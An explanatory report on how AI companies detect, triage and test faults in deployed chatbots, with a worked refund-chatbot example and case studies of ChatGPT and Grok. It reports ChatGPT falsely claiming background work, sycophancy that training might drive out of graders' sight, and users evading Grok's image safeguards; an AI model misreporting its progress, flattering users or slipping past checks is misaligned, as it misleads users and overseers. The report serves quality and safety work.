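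Conversations with signs of annoyance averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so unusual length may indicate a problem even when the user stays polite. Developers whose messages were more negative were also slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks. If annoyed users leave, the complaint rate can fall even though the product hasn't improved.

A written report takes users more effort but gives engineers more detail. In public bug trackers, users can also add examples to one another's reports. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) identified 600 reports of barriers for blind, low-vision or colour-blind developers in the trackers and forums of five coding tools. Sighted employees could easily miss such faults. But someone whose screen reader can't operate a chat panel may also be unable to reach the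 feedback button inside it, so the company also needs a reporting channel outside the product.

Social media exposes faults fastest when they are already public. Grok's antisemitic posts appeared on X, where anyone could see them. A bad answer in a private chat becomes known only if the user shares it, and few people would share a conversation about something as personal as a divorce. Journalists are slower, but they can find out what employees knew beforehand, as they did with Bard.

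### Microsoft's record of incidents

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. The services included Azure OpenAI, through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The researchers compared hundreds of thousands of AI incidents with an equal number from other cloud services. To study causes and repairs, they reviewed a smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

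| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

"People" here includes both Microsoft's engineers and its customers. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. A lower limit would catch smaller problems but cause more false alarms, and counting failed calls would not catch a fluent wrong answer at any limit. Many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service, and it was often users who reported bad output.

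AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate. Part of the delay came from finding the right team, since 14.3% of AI incidents that people reported had to move between teams. Monitors' reports usually went to the right team at once because they included the name of the failing service, and many also linked to a troubleshooting guide.

Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the severe AI incidents, configuration problems 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. The cause often wasn't clear from the symptom. Gibberish, for example, could come from a worn-out chip.

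Engineers resolved only 7.6% of these incidents by changing code, although bugs had caused about three times as many. They more often improvised a fix (22.4%) or rolled back a change (15.2%), and 19.7% of incidents cleared up on their own. Restoring service first makes sense, but it can leave the underlying bug in place.

The AI services probably differed from other services partly because they were newer. Nearly 46% were still in development or preview, and the gap might be smaller in a comparison with equally new services of other kinds. The records also end before coding agents became common. Invalid output made up only 14.5% of the severe incidents, but that figure is a poor measure of how often models give bad answers, because a plausible error enters the database only if somebody recognises and reports it.

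### Searching for faults that nobody has named

Sheahan describes a January 2026 OpenAI method that looks for bad answers through their effect on the user. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood worsens. They then consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. Finally, models group the diagnoses to show which faults recur. The method doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which faults to look for.

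In one conversation, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently described a different, weaker earthquake. When the user questioned this, it said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry before it admitted that it couldn't work in the background. The judging model detected the false promise from ChatGPT's contradictory accounts of its progress.

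Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. That makes them a good place to start, but most violations may occur in other conversations. If the mood worsened in 100 out of 1,000 conversations, and violations occurred in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, reviewing only those 100 would cover two violations and miss nine. This approach is especially likely to miss faults that please users, such as flattery, unless the mood worsens later in the conversation.

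Stronger models were better judges. Sheahan compared o1, o3 and GPT-5, in order of increasing capability, on a set of real and red-team conversations. Besides rating severity more as human experts do, the stronger models had higher F1 scores, a measure that combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of real faults that the judge flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

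This test set deliberately included a higher share of faults than real use does, which makes precision look better. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound conversations. If half the conversations are faulty, about 98% of its flags are correct, but if only one in 100 is faulty, about 29% are. People therefore need to check a sample of live flags before the company acts on the totals. Another limitation of the test is that some of the answers GPT-5 judged were its own.

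In a further check, the method reproduced differences between models that users had already discussed publicly, including complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. It also found some faults that users apparently hadn't noticed, which is stronger evidence of its value.

### Clio and private summaries of use

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced, shows analysts patterns across many conversations without showing them the conversations. It works in five steps:

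1. A model describes each conversation briefly, for example by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and summary, again without private details.
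5. A model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio assigned topics with 94% accuracy on 19,476 synthetic conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. No private information reached the final clusters in an audit of 5,000 real conversations, though Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

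Anthropic has used Clio to find faults in its safety filters by comparing their decisions with a model's ratings of the same conversations. The filters had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and then used Clio to look for risks that its red teams hadn't foreseen.

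For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts. The full protections apply when the company studies general use.

### What privacy protections hide

A minimum cluster size hides rare faults. *CLIOPATRA* gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. In a sample of one million conversations, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about ten times, so Clio would discard it even if all ten cases landed in the same cluster. The fault would have to be at least five times as common to reach the minimum. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a problem is absent.

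Removing identifying details can hide the fault. If a chatbot kept repeating a false accusation against one politician, a summary might show only that users had asked about public figures. Clio also treats details of small organisations as private, so a fault that affects a single small business may not appear in its reports.

Excluding whole groups of users biases estimates of how often faults occur. Clio's published results exclude business customers, and OpenAI's search covers only conversations that users' settings allow the company to use. Suppose a fault affects 1% of business conversations and 0.1% of consumer ones, and businesses account for 40% of conversations. The overall rate is 0.46%, but a company that reads only consumer conversations will estimate 0.1%, however many it reads. The direction of the bias is often unknown, because people who opt out may have more sensitive conversations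 or may just be more careful with settings.

Deleting old conversations makes trends harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study conversations that could distort users' beliefs or decisions, but Anthropic hadn't kept ordinary conversations long enough to show changes over a year. The researchers instead used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Risky conversations became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause could have been changes in the models, the users or the kinds of people who give ratings. For instance, if models make fewer obvious mistakes, users will rate fewer conversations thumbs-down for that reason, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the set even if they haven't become more common overall.

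These losses are a reason to collect better evidence with users' permission while keeping the protections. A company can ask someone who reports a fault to share that one conversation. It can also give business customers its graders to run on their own records and ask them to return only the counts. Both methods rely on volunteers, so neither gives a representative sample.

### Reports from outside researchers

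Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security holes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Those policies were far more welcoming to security holes than to bad answers:

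| Kind of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

OpenAI says it excludes problems with model behaviour because it can't fix them directly, one at a time. Google explains that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. These are fair reasons not to pay for every false statement, since paying could bring in thousands of reports that no single repair would resolve, but they are weaker reasons for having nowhere to send such reports. Eight companies, including OpenAI, accept them through a separate channel without paying for them. In its policy, Anthropic actively invites reports about the safety of its models.

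Incident databases collect the harms that these policies tend to exclude. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, researchers and the public, and Piao and colleagues matched 320 of its entries to companies in their study. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about these problems. The database relies heavily on the press, so it probably overstates problems that make news and misses security holes that companies quietly repair. Its entries show what can go wrong, but its counts can't show which company's product fails most often.

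A researcher who finds a flaw may have to report it many times, because an attack that works on one company's model will often work on others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although developers said they also need its version and how the person accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Only three systems let people report anonymously.

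Longpre and colleagues built a form that can produce one report for several developers, security agencies and databases. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, not just security holes, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. It has up to 30 fields, six of which are required. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence, the form directs the person reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

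The reporting form's benefits are still mostly potential. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But when they released the form in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Easier reporting could also overwhelm companies with duplicate reports, and no trial has yet shown that the form speeds up repairs.

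All of these channels are voluntary. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to be reported, but an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Many user complaints, such as those about a chatbot's condescending tone, would fall outside such a duty anyway.

### How many reports lead to a fix

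The best public evidence comes from the bug trackers of coding tools, but it is hard to interpret because reports can be closed without the fault being fixed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) finds that 81.8% of reports for Google's Gemini CLI had been closed, about the same as for ordinary software such as GitHub CLI (82.1%). For OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, 54.0% had been closed and 3,965 were still open.

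OpenCode's median time to resolve a report was 0.82 days, compared with 10.84 for Gemini CLI. OpenCode's median is probably short because its developers handle easy reports quickly and leave the rest. It also covers only resolved reports, which were 54% of the total. The median across all reports, including those still open, would be the time it took to resolve about 93% of the resolved ones, which could be far longer than a day.

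Looking for confirmed bugs gives much lower figures. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) started with closed bug reports and removed duplicates, obsolete versions, developers' own test entries and users' mistakes:

| Tool | All reports | Closed bug reports | Left after removals | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 | 16% |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 | 31% |
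| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 | 4% |

These shares aren't fix rates either, because many of the other reports were feature requests or were still open, and teams differ in how carefully they label bugs. But the shares do show that a closure rate like Gemini CLI's is a poor measure of repairs.

Among coding tools with GitHub trackers, Haque found differences in how much maintainers took part in accessibility reports and in how those reports were closed. The same closure rate can therefore mean different things for two tools. A user whose report disappears without explanation has little reason to write another.

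A company could estimate the share of reports that lead to a fix by choosing 200 at random each quarter and following each one to its outcome. A sample of that size would give an estimate accurate to within about seven percentage points. Sampling support tickets and thumbs-down ratings in the same way would show whether complaints from ordinary users are less likely to lead to a fix than bug reports from programmers.

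## Turning a failure into a new test

A repair can fail without anyone noticing, and a later change can undo it. Teams therefore turn each serious fault into a test that they run on every later version. For a generative AI product, the work has seven steps:

1. Reproduce the fault and record how often it happens.
2. Isolate the cause by removing or changing one thing at a time.
3. Fix it.
4. Write a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one.
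5. Add variants, so that the fix has to work in more than one conversation.
6. Decide whether failing the test blocks a release.
7. Work out what class of fault it belongs to, and test the rest of the class.

Few teams have time to do this for every complaint, so they have to choose which faults to work on.

### Sorting many failures

Teams often use error analysis to choose which failures to turn into tests. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) call it the most important activity in evaluation. They teach a course on the subject, and Shankar also led the study that named criteria drift.

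Someone who knows the field reads complete records of conversations and writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. Noting the first failure in each conversation is usually enough, because later ones often follow from it. The reader then groups the notes into named categories and counts the notes in each. The reader continues until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the categories. Husain and Shankar suggest a varied pool of about 100 conversations.

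The categories come last because writing the grading criteria before looking at any data is a common mistake, according to *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026). An AI agent can search for more examples of a failure, but Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate at least 30 conversations first, because early suggestions from the agent can bias the annotator. Agents can also group the notes badly. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson in which ChatGPT left out a whole category, the failure to call a tool.

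This advice comes from experience, not from experiments comparing methods. A random sample of 100 conversations is also small enough to have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of conversations. A team that wants to rank faults by frequency needs a random sample, because if an agent picks out conversations that probably contain failures, the counts will overstate how common those failures are.

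An imaginary furniture shop has a support chatbot that answers questions by searching the shop's policy pages. The team reads 200 randomly chosen conversations and rates the severity of each kind of failure from 1 to 10. The last column uses the three choices in a guide by Langfuse, which sells tools for this work: fix the fault, measure it with a grader, or just monitor it.

| Failure | Conversations out of 200 | Severity | Frequency × severity | Decision |
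|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund the shop doesn't give | 6 | 10 | 60 | Fix |
| Won't pass the customer to a person | 18 | 3 | 54 | Fix next |
| Gives outdated delivery times | 9 | 4 | 36 | Measure |
| Writes too much | 22 | 1 | 22 | Monitor |

The ranking is rough because six cases in 200 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%, and the severity scores are opinions. Some failures should skip the ranking. If the chatbot gave one customer another customer's address, the team would fix that first even if it had happened only once.

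### The chatbot that promised refunds

The shop gives refunds within 30 days, except on clearance goods. A customer writes that a clearance lamp doesn't suit the room, and the chatbot replies that a full refund is on its way.

To reproduce the fault, the team saves the conversation along with the product's version, the customer's order and the policy text that the search returned. It sends the customer's last message 20 times and gets six false promises, so the true rate for this conversation is probably between 15% and 52%. Bakshi's notes recommend finding a simpler way to reproduce a fault that appeared in a long conversation. Here, a single message asking for a refund on a clearance lamp produces false promises at the same observed rate, 30 in 100 runs.

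The team then makes one change at a time and repeats the 100 runs:

| Change | False promises in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Use the previous model | 28 |
| Remove "do all you can to satisfy the customer" from the system prompt | 22 |
| Paste the clearance rule into the prompt by hand | 3 |
| Make both of the last two changes | 0 |

Pasting in the rule makes by far the biggest difference, so the main fault is in the search. It found the general returns page but missed a separate page with the exception for clearance goods. The instruction to satisfy the customer may also matter, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as 30 against 22 about one time in five. Testing changes together is worthwhile because some faults appear only when causes combine. Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt in the same way and found that the prompt's length limits, combined with other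 prompt changes, had hurt coding.

The shop merges the two policy pages so the search can't return the rule without its exception. It also removes the line from the system prompt, because a few false promises remained when it only merged the pages.

Next, the team needs a grader. A program that looks for the word "refund" can't distinguish "I've arranged a refund" from "I can't offer a refund", so the team uses a model. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples of each kind of failure for a model grader. The shop's returns manager labels 200 replies, half of which contain false promises made by the old version. The team puts 20 replies in the grader's prompt as examples, uses 90 to improve the prompt, and keeps the last 90 for one final check.

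skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for AI agents, sets a target of more than 90% both for bad answers caught and for good answers passed. In the final check, the shop's grader catches 42 of 45 false promises and passes 43 of 45 sound replies. Both figures meet the target, but with so few examples the grader's true catch rate could be as low as 82%.

The manager's labels may be wrong too. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan reports often seeing a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2 to 0.3 between human labellers, and says that tired labellers can miss half of the defects. A refund rule leaves less room for disagreement than tone does, but the manager should still work in short sessions and have a colleague label some of the same replies.

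The shop wants 95% confidence that the chatbot makes false promises to fewer than 1% of customers who ask for such refunds. That takes 299 independent runs without a failure. The team plans to run each variant four times, and runs of the same prompt tend to give the same result. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.3 times as many runs. It also has to allow for a grader that may catch only 82% of failures:

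299 × 1.3 / 0.82 ≈ 474 runs

So the team writes 120 variants and runs each one four times. The variants cover other clearance goods, angry and polite customers, several languages, long conversations, and customers who claim that an employee has already agreed to the refund. The team uses the old version's results to check whether 0.1 was a fair guess for the correlation between runs of the same variant. If the correlation were 0.5, the team would need about 228 variants. Running 365 variants once each would remove the need to guess, but the team would have to write about three times as many.

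The old version makes false promises in 101 of the 480 runs, and the new version makes none. The team runs both because a test that the old version also passes doesn't detect the fault. The grader will wrongly flag about 21 of 480 sound replies, so the manager reads every flagged reply before it counts as a failure. The team also writes 40 prompts in which the customer is entitled to a refund, to check that the chatbot doesn't now turn these customers away.

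False promises cost the shop money and mislead customers, so the team makes this a blocking test. Blocking a release after a single failure would be too strict, because even a version that made false promises only 0.1% of the time would be blocked about 26% of the time. The team therefore blocks the release if the first round produces two or more failures. If it produces one, the team runs 120 fresh variants and blocks the release if any of them fail. This reduces needless delays for the 0.1% version to about 10%. A version that fails 1% of the time would pass about 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% under the stricter rule.

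The team can classify the fault by its effect or its cause, and each suggests different tests. The effect was a promise the company hadn't authorised, so the team should also test questions about discounts, delivery dates and free repairs. The fault occurred because the search separated a rule from its exception, which might also happen with a warranty that doesn't cover batteries, even though no refund is involved.

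### When results don't lead to a repair

In this example, five sets of runs revealed the cause. But many teams have evaluation results and can't turn them into improvements, a problem Van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. It affected 17 of their 19 interviewees.

Some results are too vague to act on. One woman found a training chatbot patronising. Its makers accepted this but couldn't tell whether to change its tone, persona, reply length or the order of the conversation. An interviewee pointed out that even a precise score, such as 4.6 out of ten, gives a team nothing to work on unless it knows what caused the score. The cause may be the prompt, the retrieval step, the model or, as another interviewee put it, "the combination of these six things."

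Some teams discarded everything and started again, while others released products with known faults. One interviewee asked what would happen if the chatbot scored 0.5 for groundedness (how well its answers matched the customer's documents). The best answer was that the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead to the product being withdrawn.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three ways to close the gap:

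- Plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, write down its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust.
- Keep a shared record of what people notice, and meet for half an hour each week to update the criteria.
- Change one thing at a time, and record the change, the date, the effect and whether the team kept it.

These strategies come from interviews and related studies, and no trial has compared teams that use them with teams that don't. The third makes causes much easier to find, but it can miss combinations of settings, and six components with two settings each have 64 of them. None of the strategies defines "patronising" precisely. Somebody has to do that by reading the conversations and marking the sentences that gave offence, as in error analysis.

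### Promised changes and demonstrated ones

Companies usually promise changes at the end of their postmortems, and it can take months to learn whether those changes worked. After the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, lists reduced sycophancy among the new models' main advances.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's sycophancy scores, where lower is better. On fixed prompts chosen to resemble real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The drop in live use is especially useful evidence because a model tuned only to the fixed prompts might not have improved with real users. The live figures were preliminary, though, and OpenAI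 took both sets of measurements itself. The results show that the test exists and that the score improved, but not whether OpenAI would have delayed GPT-5 over a bad score.

The same commentary accepts that making such obvious flattery subtler is a large improvement in the short term. But it argues that training against one behaviour won't work in the long term, because the model may learn to flatter in ways people don't notice. The score could then keep improving while the grader misses more and more flattery. Having people label each new model's answers would show whether this is happening.

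OpenAI has also extended its testing to a related fault, emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new test sets, including one for this fault, which the company used to compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October update. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted.

xAI's record with Grok is worse. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without a review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler.

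Publishing the prompts helped outsiders but didn't prevent the failure. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) could point to a new public instruction telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. US lawmakers then asked xAI which safety tests it completes before an update and whether any of them cover antisemitism (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). In a statement quoted by Engadget, xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, but it did not describe a new test.

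Grok's next major failure involved images. In late December 2025, xAI added a button for editing pictures posted on X. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Some got around the safeguards by using harmless-looking words. DW reported that X announced technical measures in January to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

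For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the fix. Grok still produced sexualized images at times, even after the reporters told it that the people shown did not consent. A version of the story in LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of these images, but that the chatbot still produced them when asked. People can reach Grok through its account on X, a chatbot built into X, or a separate app and website, so a test of the fix needed variants for each.

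In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked. xAI couldn't estimate how many harmful images its separate app had produced because it had no reliable way to count them. Without a count, it would struggle to show that any fix had reduced the number. The companies disagreed with the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps. But they agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved, according to the Commissioner's news release (2026).

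A day later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. This is weaker evidence about the image generator, because hosting old images is a different fault from making new ones. In November, two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported. The attorneys general allege that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, but the courts have not yet ruled on the claim.

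### Preparing for the last failure

One objection to this procedure is that it prepares a company for the failure it has just had, while the next one will be different. Grok's text failures support this objection. xAI had promised to control employees' changes to the prompt, but the July failure came from a code update. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem focused on the servers that run its models. In 2026, according to the company, those servers were working normally and the faults were in Claude Code itself.

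Tests for past failures aren't enough, but they are necessary because old faults also return. Grok's July update brought back instructions that xAI had already retired, and a test of how Grok replies in threads full of abuse might have caught them.

Tests can catch more failures when they cover a whole class of fault, as the shop's did with unauthorised promises. A repair can cover a class too. After the trouble with its length limits, for example, Anthropic added guidance that changes written for one model should apply only to that model. Deciding how wide to make the class is difficult. "Clearance refunds" is too narrow to catch a false promise of a discount, and "bad advice" is too broad for anyone to write a usable criterion.

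Teams can audit for faults that nobody has named. OpenAI has had models search replayed and real conversations for unexpected misbehaviour. Error analysis serves the same purpose on a smaller scale, because the reader starts without categories. Husain and Shankar recommend repeating it often. A team could read 100 random conversations every month, even when every test passes.

Companies can also learn from one another's failures, since their own products may fail in the same way. Because xAI and Anthropic published their accounts, any developer can check whether an instruction to match the user's tone makes its chatbot repeat abuse, or whether its agent loses its earlier reasoning after an idle hour. Incident registers are less useful for this. The OECD's entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) is based on Reuters' reporting, and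 journalists can seldom identify the setting or line of code that a tester would need.

Companies have reasons to keep such details private. A frank postmortem can help attackers and competitors, and a company facing lawsuits, as xAI is, may worry that the other side will quote it in court. Companies could still remove customers' details and share the test itself, including its variants and labelled answers. Another company could run it on its own product without seeing the first company's code.
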